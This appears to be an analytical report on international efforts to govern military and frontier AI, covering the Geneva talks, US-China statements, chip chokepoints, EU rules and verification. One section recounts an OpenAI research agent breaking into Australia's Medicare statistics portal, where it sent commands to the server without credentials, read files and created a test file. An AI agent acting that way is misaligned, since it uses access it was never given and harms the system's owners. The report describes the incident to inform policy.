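The main argument for staying in Geneva is that the countries with the weapons are there. South Korea's delegate said the rules would be practical and effective only if all the major states took part, and India and Japan made similar points. A treaty without the United States, Russia, China, India and Israel would at first mostly regulate countries that do not make autonomous weapons. The seven countries that proposed negotiations in November are not among the main producers.

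The argument is weaker here than for frontier AI models, which need data centres that few countries can afford. A small workshop can turn a commercial drone into a weapon and add software that recognises vehicles. Many countries that make no autonomous weapons today could therefore make them in a few years, and a treaty would bind them before they had an industry to protect. A country at war may also support such a treaty. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) reports that autonomous weapons are reaching the battlefield in Ukraine, yet LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026) reports that the Ukrainian government was among those that supported or would have accepted a protocol. However, Ukraine had joined the Mine Ban Treaty and stopped observing it when Ukrainian forces were losing ground.

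It would be difficult to use stigma to put pressure on states outside the treaty. Researchers can identify a landmine from its fragments and often tell which country made it. But the same drone can attack under a pilot's control or choose its own targets. Unless investigators recovered the software and its records, an army accused of breaking the rules could say that a soldier had picked the target, and outsiders could not easily disprove it. A treaty that included the great powers would have the same problem, and neither the rolling text nor the campaigners' proposals solve it.

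Supporters of a treaty probably lose little by waiting until 2028, since the elements they might take to New York will still be available. But armies are adopting the weapons now and will be harder to persuade once they depend on them. By 2028 the supporters may have to choose between accepting a weak instrument that the great powers would sign and blocking it to protect a stronger norm. Members of the cluster munitions convention faced the same choice in 2011, but they already had a treaty of their own to protect, which supporters of an autonomous weapons treaty do not yet have.

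### Declarations and summits

While the Geneva talks continued, governments also made non-binding commitments on military AI. In February 2023, the United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which covers all military uses of AI, from logistics to weapons. Countries that endorse it undertake to review new systems for legality, test them, train the people who use them, have senior officials oversee the most consequential ones, and be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. Nearly 60 countries had endorsed it by the end of 2024, but China and Russia had not.

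The United States unveiled the declaration in The Hague, at the first of three summits on responsible military AI that smaller states organised. The Netherlands and South Korea hosted that summit together, and the next two were in Seoul and in A Coruña, Spain. The table compares these efforts with the statements by American and Chinese leaders.

| Text | Date | Endorsed by | United States | China |
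|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call to action, The Hague | February 2023 | About 60 countries | Yes | Yes |
| Political Declaration | From 2023 | Nearly 60 countries | Yes | No |
| Blueprint for action, Seoul | September 2024 | About 60 countries | Yes | No |
| Statement on nuclear weapons, Lima | November 2024 | Two leaders | Yes | Yes |
| Declaration, A Coruña | February 2026 | 35 of the 85 countries present | No | No |
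| Understanding in Shenzhen | November 2026 | No joint text | Described by Bessent | Not confirmed in this form |

China endorsed the first summit's text, which was very general, but not the more specific second one. The United States endorsed both but declined the third under a different president. The number of endorsements fell by about two-fifths between Seoul and A Coruña. This record counts against the idea that voluntary texts build support gradually, although the organisers could hardly have prevented the change of policy in Washington.

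The Political Declaration has had a less visible success. Both the declaration and the Geneva draft include legal reviews, realistic testing, training against excessive trust in machines, and the ability to deactivate a weapon. A great power is more likely to accept rules it has already promised to follow, so the declaration may have made it easier for the United States to join the September consensus. It may also have limited what the United States would accept, since the two governments that cut the draft left the parts closest to existing American practice largely intact.

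### Two statements on human control

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024 and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The White House published the sentence, and the Chinese government's account of the meeting repeated the point, according to Báo Gia Lai's *Mỹ và Trung Quốc tuyên bố nhất trí*. The promise covers one specific decision, which only the highest leaders take. It was easy to make because neither country is known to have wanted a machine to take that decision.

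The understanding of November 2026 would cover much more, but Bessent described its scope in different ways during the interview. According to a Reuters report on AsiaOne, he first said that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". (SI, for "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's name for AI.) He then said that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and later that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

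Bessent's first version could restrict a single drone choosing a single target. His last would restrict almost nothing, because no government is likely to start a major operation without a human deciding to. Suppose a general approves an attack across a whole front and sends out a thousand drones that choose their own targets. That would satisfy the last version but break the first, and it would probably also break the Geneva text unless commanders had limited where and what the drones could attack.

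"Involved" is also a weak word. The Washington Post reported that American forces used Anthropic's AI to help find and destroy nearly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran. One officer checking those targets in turn would have had about 86 seconds for each, while a team of ten working in parallel would have had about 14 minutes. A human is involved in both cases, but only the team would have much chance of noticing a mistake.

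The Chinese account confirms none of Bessent's versions. Xinhua, the state news agency, reported that Xi had told Trump the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Xinhua's report did not mention military decisions. Xi's government may have agreed privately to something more specific, or Bessent may have made a general remark sound like a commitment. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how the arrangement would work or who would monitor it. On the public evidence, the 2024 statement is the firmer of the two because both governments put it in writing.

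War on the Rocks (2026) classed the AI channel and dialogue announced in September as confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that make rivals more transparent to each other without limiting their weapons. The Shenzhen understanding seems to be another. Such measures can be useful, but a government can easily abandon them, as Russia did in 2023 when it stopped sharing information about its forces under a European agreement. Neither country has slowed down. On 30 September Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, according to Frudd.

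### Whether the wording came from Geneva

The Geneva negotiations probably had little influence on the Shenzhen wording. American diplomats had just helped delete a rule on checking targets, and they were opposing a binding treaty on the day of Bessent's interview. Bessent also spoke of involvement in a major operation, while the draft refers to judgement and control over the use of a weapon. The Pentagon already had a policy, updated in January 2023, that requires commanders and operators to exercise appropriate human judgement over autonomous weapons. China's phrase about human control had appeared in its account of the September summit, and War on the Rocks connects that with the nuclear statement of 2024.

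Both governments also had their own reason to agree. War on the Rocks mentions a false, AI-generated intelligence report that nearly "started a war" between them in spring 2026. Such a scare would be enough to convince leaders that machines should not start wars, without urging from Austria or Brazil.

The case for outside influence is stronger for the 2024 statement, though its origins were largely American. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France promised to keep humans in control of decisions about using nuclear weapons. The United States put the same promise in the first version of its Political Declaration but removed it before other countries endorsed the final version in November 2023. The blueprint from South Korea's summit in Seoul included it in September 2024, two months before the Lima meeting. China did not endorse the blueprint, but at Lima it agreed with Biden on a shorter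 sentence on the same subject. The summit may have kept the idea under discussion after the United States dropped it from its declaration. But American officials were also raising it with China directly, so the two countries could easily have agreed on the same sentence without the Seoul summit.

Smaller organisations had some influence on the vocabulary earlier. The British campaign group Article 36 began promoting the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013, and diplomats in Geneva spent the following years arguing about it. By 2026 even Russia accepted that humans must control autonomous weapons, but it refused to let others define control. Two leaders can therefore endorse human control in general terms without committing to much, so the definition is what is worth negotiating.

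The bilateral understanding could still be useful in Geneva. When the expert group resumes, a delegate from Mexico or Ireland could propose Bessent's first sentence as a draft article. The American delegation would then have to accept it, explain that the understanding applies only to major operations, or say that Bessent had misspoken.

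## How far the arms-control record applies to frontier AI

A method that worked on mines or warheads may fail on AI. A government can order its army to destroy its landmines, but frontier models belong to companies, which sell access to them around the world and replace them within months. Some of these differences strengthen the case for starting with a US-China deal, while others give smaller states an opening they lacked with weapons.

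### Who has the models

Many members of the Mine Ban Treaty had their own mines to destroy, so they could reduce the number worldwide without help from the great powers. The signatories of the Call for Control have no frontier models to give up and, according to the Paris Peace Forum's figures, at most a tenth of the computing power. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) defines an AI middle power partly by its lack of a frontier developer. Such a jurisdiction cannot regulate a model at its creation, but it has some influence over how companies deploy the model and what they must show about it.

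Smaller states fare slightly better in looser counts. According to Brookings, South Korea's science ministry credits the United States with 59 "notable" models in 2025, China with 35 and South Korea with eight. Brookings still considers the Korean models weaker than the best American and Chinese ones.

For limits on training, this difference favours the great-power route. The closest parallel among weapons treaties is the one banning nuclear weapons, because none of its 75 members has such weapons. But private ownership helps coalitions somewhat, because American AI companies have customers in most of the countries behind the Call, whereas nuclear missiles have no comparable market there. Ten companies also signed the Paris Call, although the US government did not.

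### The break-in at Medicare

In the early hours of 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages that the government gave to parliament. The agent had first tried and failed to get non-public data from another health agency. It then found it could send instructions to Medicare's server through the portal's public interface, without an account or password. It read parts of some program files, listed others, and created a small test file.

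OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August but did not tell the Australian government until 10 September, 83 days after the break-in. It emailed an inbox for public tip-offs, where staff noticed the message a day and a half later. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after OpenAI sent the email, about two days before Australia's name appeared on the Call. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach in New York on 23 September. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that he complained about the delay and said investigators would also examine why the government's own systems had missed the intrusion.

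The damage was slight. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the portal held aggregate statistics, that OpenAI found no evidence the agent had reached patient records, and that the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor". But Australia trains no frontier models, and nobody there had done anything to cause the incident. Its position resembles Japan's in 1954, when fallout from an American nuclear test reached the crew of a fishing boat. A country in that position has a good claim to a say in the rules.

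So far the incident mostly supports the case for groundwork. On 10 November Albanese announced that companies would have to report cyber incidents and "misaligned behaviour", roughly, an AI system doing things its developers did not intend. The Express Tribune's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026) reports that he also plans a regulator with powers to evaluate models and impose significant penalties, and that the bill should reach parliament in 2027. OpenAI and Anthropic had told parliament they would welcome a reporting duty, and acknowledged that they currently decide for themselves whether to notify anyone. Australian officials will have to define "misaligned behaviour" precisely enough for a court, and other countries could copy the definition. The US-China incident channel cannot replace a reporting duty, because neither government has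 promised to pass its notices on to Australia.

The incident is less useful for a campaign of stigma, because few voters will be as angry about a list of file names as they were about children maimed by mines. A more harmful break-in could change that. The Cambridge mathematician Maurice Chiodo, like Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, thinks policymakers should start by enforcing existing laws against computer intrusion, according to the Cyprus Mail.

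### What the great powers would give up

Landmines mattered little to the American army, which had hardly used them for years. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that Trump has said the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" superintelligence, which he calls "almost completely good". The United States and China are competing to lead in the technology. The success of the landmine ban is therefore weak evidence that stigma would restrain either of them.

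Nuclear weapons are a better comparison, because both superpowers thought them vital. The United States and the Soviet Union limited other countries first and later capped some of their own forces, but each accepted a cap only if the other did too. A government that thinks AI will decide its rivalry with another country will probably also insist that its rival accept the same limits. A bilateral deal is therefore more necessary for the limits that require the most sacrifice, but also harder to reach.

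Coalitions of smaller states have the best prospects with rules that would restrict the great powers least, such as rules on reporting incidents and containing AI agents. Neither Washington nor Beijing gains anything when an agent breaks into a health portal, and these rules would let AI development continue. Similarly, the superpowers gave up nuclear testing in the atmosphere in 1963 because they could continue underground. A cap on training is more like the comprehensive test ban, which countries did not sign until 1996 and which has still not taken effect.

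Leaders could also come to see less value in AI. On 22 November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that he found it hard to imagine people keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than they are. If Trump or Xi came to agree with him, he would see a limit on training as less of a sacrifice.

### The inputs that smaller countries make

Unlike the campaigners against landmines, some middle powers supply things that the great powers' industries cannot easily do without. Allen (2025) lists the Netherlands, Germany, South Korea, Japan and Taiwan among the countries that control chokepoints in chipmaking. According to Scher and colleagues, Taiwan's TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced logic chips, and probably only two or three factories can run the process it uses for most AI chips.

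The table shows what would happen if each supplier stopped selling. The timings are rough estimates based on where each input enters production.

| Input | Main supplier | What a halt would stop | When buyers would feel it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuits | The Dutch company ASML, the only maker | New production lines, and repairs if ASML also withdrew its engineers | A year or more for new lines, months for repairs |
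| Silicon wafers and light-sensitive coatings | Japanese companies | Production at existing factories | Weeks to months, depending on stocks |
| High-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor | Two or three companies, including two in South Korea | Assembly of new AI chips | Weeks to months |
| Advanced logic chips | TSMC in Taiwan | Deliveries of new AI processors | Weeks to months |

None of these measures would switch off an existing data centre. Suppose an American company has 100 units of computing power, expects to add another 100 at an even rate over the next year, and keeps three months of deliveries in stock. If all supplies stopped today, it could still use its stock to reach 125 units and go on training models. It would end the year 75 units short of the 200 it had expected.

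Buyers would also adapt. According to *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026), a restriction usually hurts at once, because manufacturers need time to approve new suppliers, but encourages stockpiling, substitutes and subsidised competitors over the longer term. Japan set off much the same process in July 2019 by requiring a separate licence for each shipment of three chipmaking chemicals to South Korea. Korean factories kept running while the government paid for domestic production, and Japan lifted the controls in 2023.

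Much of the leverage over China is already gone. Under American pressure, the Dutch government withheld permission for ASML to export extreme-ultraviolet machines to China, so ASML has never delivered one there. The remaining leverage is mainly over older equipment. Capstone's *The US’ Unprecedented Threat to Foreign Semiconductor Firms* estimates that ASML could lose up to $8 billion in Chinese revenue if Washington extended its export rules to Dutch and Japanese toolmakers. The United States can therefore partly decide how the Netherlands uses its chokepoint.

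The Netherlands has found it hard to use that chokepoint against the United States. In November 2022 its trade minister, Liesje Schreinemacher, said Washington could not simply impose controls because "the Americans need us too." The following year the Dutch government introduced controls the Americans had asked for. *Challenges to Chokepoints*, a case study drawing on interviews with former senior officials from both countries, concludes that ASML gives the Dutch little leverage in isolation.

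One reason is that ASML itself needs foreign suppliers, including an American factory that makes its light sources. South Korean memory makers also import machinery and chemicals, and *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) concludes that no company or country in the supply chain is fully autonomous. The suppliers would therefore have to act together, but only the Netherlands and Germany signed the Call in September. Japan, South Korea and Taiwan also depend on American military support. Oxford Political Review's *Beyond the Carney Moment* notes that middle powers could not agree on a common statement when the United States and Israel attacked Iran in February 2026, weeks after Mark Carney had urged them to unite.

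Both great powers could retaliate. Brookings expects that Washington might attach conditions to chip licences, use its security relationships to discourage members, or put tariffs on semiconductors and chipmaking equipment. China introduced export licences for gallium and germanium in 2023 and for seven rare earths in April 2025, and it mines about 70 per cent of the world's rare earths, according to Grosswald's *Semiconductor Sanctions and Military Technology*. Pressure is more plausible from countries that hold chokepoints than from countries with only a treaty to offer, but the countries that hold them would take most of the risk.

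### The European market

Bradford, Li and Waxman (2025) argue that Europe has some power in the contest over chips, because it has a very large market as well as ASML. The market may be easier to use as leverage. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, though the EU has postponed other parts of the law.

The strictest rules apply to models that pose what the Act calls systemic risk. The law presumes that a model does so if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP of computation, ten times the level at which MIRI's draft treaty would prohibit training altogether. The developer must evaluate the model, reduce the risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. The Commission can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can require it to restrict or withdraw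 a model. A company with $50 billion in revenue could be fined at most $1.5 billion, but it might lose more if it had to leave the European market.

The EU doesn't need American or Chinese consent to set rules for its own market. Brookings accepts that access to the European market has changed the behaviour of American technology companies, although it argues that regulation without independent capability can manage dependence but not end it. Market rules can help lay groundwork and apply mild pressure, since a developer that has prepared an evaluation for the EU could give the same one to Australia or Canada.

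The main gap in these rules is that they apply mostly to models a company offers to customers. The agent that entered the Medicare portal was internal and lacked the safeguards of OpenAI's public models, so a law modeled on the European one might not have covered it. A company could also delay releasing its models in Europe. Chinese developers that publish their models for anyone to download may have few European sales to lose.

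Washington treats some foreign digital rules as trade barriers. In June 2025 Canada dropped a tax on digital services after Trump broke off trade talks over it. Two months later he threatened tariffs and chip export restrictions against countries whose digital taxes and regulations, in his view, discriminated against American companies. Washington also criticized Australia's ban on social media for children under 16, but Australia went on to plan an AI regulator. Such pressure works on some governments some of the time, and an AI rule that cost American companies more than Canada's tax would probably attract more of it.

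### How Washington cut off foreign users

The United States can act much faster than any of its suppliers. On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received an export-control order to stop all foreign nationals from using its most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including the company's own employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone.

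The letter did not explain the government's concern in any detail. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards, and said the finding was too narrow to justify recalling a model available to hundreds of millions of people. The company supported the government having the power to block unsafe models, but wanted the law to set out a transparent process.

The government relaxed the order in stages. It first let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos 5 again, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). It lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and Fable 5 came back the next day. Anthropic promised to let federal authorities test future models before their release. The government also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, DW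 reported.

Nobody has shown that the order was meant to put pressure on allied governments, and American customers lost access too. Still, if a coalition withheld lithography machines, the effect might take more than a year to appear, while the United States could cut off the coalition's access to the best models the same evening. It could also target the cutoff more precisely than in June, because blocking a country is easier than checking each user's passport. The affected countries could fall back on Chinese models or on older ones, since Anthropic's other models stayed available throughout the June cutoff.

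The episode is evidence against a strategy of pressure, but it is encouraging for a US-China agreement, because a president who can stop a company's foreign sales within hours could probably enforce an agreed limit quickly. But the June order only restricted who could use two finished models, and a limit on training would affect the companies' future much more.

### What a coalition could check by itself

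A coalition could learn much about the supply of chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that fewer than 20 factories can make AI chips, and considers tracking chips from the factory more useful between rival states than monitoring data centres. AI chips are also fairly easy to recognise by their large memory and circuits for multiplying matrices. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that trade records can help expose smugglers who move hardware through third countries. Most of this would require cooperation from Taiwan and South Korea, but not from the United States or China.

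The biggest data centres are also visible, since their power lines and cooling plants appear in commercial satellite images. A country can test any model sold within its borders, at least in the version that customers get.

It is much harder to establish what the chips are doing. From outside, a data centre training a new model looks much like one running an existing model for customers. A developer can also split a training run among several smaller sites, or keep a finished model for internal use. A coalition could not track chips from a wholly Chinese supply chain, and it would have no right to inspect chips that American companies already own.

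Sweden and Norway were better placed to detect nuclear tests during the Cold War than smaller states are to detect AI training runs today. Norwegian instruments could record a Soviet test without Soviet permission, but a training run produces no comparable signal abroad. The 1962 dispute over inspection would therefore recur and be harder to settle, this time over whether satellites and shipping records are enough or inspectors need access to data centres.

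Researchers are working on devices that would report what a chip is doing. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that these must advance beyond prototypes and be able to resist attacks by governments. TSMC makes processors to its customers' designs, so Taiwan could hardly add such a device without American chip companies' agreement. A limit on training would therefore need inspection arrangements that only the great powers can grant. But a coalition could begin counting chips now, and the results would help American and Chinese negotiators check each other's declarations.

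### Years for treaties, months for models

The partial test ban came nine years after Nehru first asked for a halt to testing, and the ban on chemical weapons took about ten years to negotiate. The landmine treaty was much quicker. Governments signed it 14 months after Lloyd Axworthy's invitation, and it took effect 15 months later.

Even the landmine timetable would be slow for AI. The 1997 definition of an antipersonnel mine fits as well today as it did then, but a fixed cap on computation could allow increasingly capable models. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds a year. If that continued, the requirement would fall by a factor of 3.6 by the time governments signed a treaty and about 14 by the time it took effect. A cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would then allow a model as capable as one that takes about 1.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train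 today, which is above the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Over five years, the usual interval between review conferences of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the factor would be 243.

Events in 2026 also suggest that governments have little time. In June the Australian Signals Directorate's *Five Eyes cyber security agencies statement* (2026) warned that assumptions about cyber risk can become outdated in "months, not years". (The Five Eyes are Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States.) OpenAI took nearly three months to find and report one break-in, and Australia's bill on such reports will not reach parliament until 2027. If AI agents improve at anything like the pace the agencies describe, the law will have to cover incidents that its drafters have not yet seen.

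A shortage of time counts most heavily against a strategy that relies on a norm spreading from country to country, which took decades for women's suffrage. It favors the great powers, which can act quickly once they agree. They negotiated the 1963 test ban in ten days in Moscow, but they drew on years of earlier argument about inspection. The seismic network, too, was largely designed before negotiators wanted it. Early technical work is therefore also a sensible response to a shortage of time.

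The chokepoints will not last indefinitely either. Chinese engineers have reportedly built a prototype extreme-ultraviolet machine, although Grosswald does not expect a commercially viable one before about 2030. *The Closing Window* recommends that governments keep chipmaking concentrated and sell the machines only to places likely to accept future inspections. The Netherlands could adopt that rule without asking a great power. But the rule might antagonise countries that want their own chip factories, including India, whose population a coalition would probably need to reach the 20 per cent trigger in Amadori's plan.

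### Matching the precedents to AI

No single treaty is a close precedent for governing frontier AI as a whole. The table shows which AI governance task each precedent resembles most and which it is least useful for.

| Precedent | Most like | Least like |
|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban Treaty | Preventing break-ins by AI agents while development continues | Capping the capability of new models |
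| Non-Proliferation Treaty | A US-China agreement to keep frontier training out of other countries | Slowing development in the United States and China |
| Treaty of Tlatelolco | A separate pledge by the great powers not to use AI-run cyberattacks against a coalition's members | Limiting what the great powers train at home |
| Seismic experts' group | Designing model tests and chip tracking before a treaty exists | Detecting a training run from abroad |
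| Australia's chemical weapons draft | Finishing a text on incident reports that Washington and Beijing both want | Starting talks that neither wants |
| Mine Ban Treaty | Rules for the members' own governments and armed forces | Persuading a great power to give up a model it values |
| Failed cluster munitions protocol of 2011 | Deciding whether to endorse a weak standard written by the great powers | Testing models already on sale in members' markets |
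| Treaty banning nuclear weapons | A ban on superintelligence among countries that cannot build it | Reporting duties for companies that sell to members |
| High Ambition Coalition at the Paris climate talks | Gathering support quietly before a G20 summit | Creating an inspectorate that has no forum yet |
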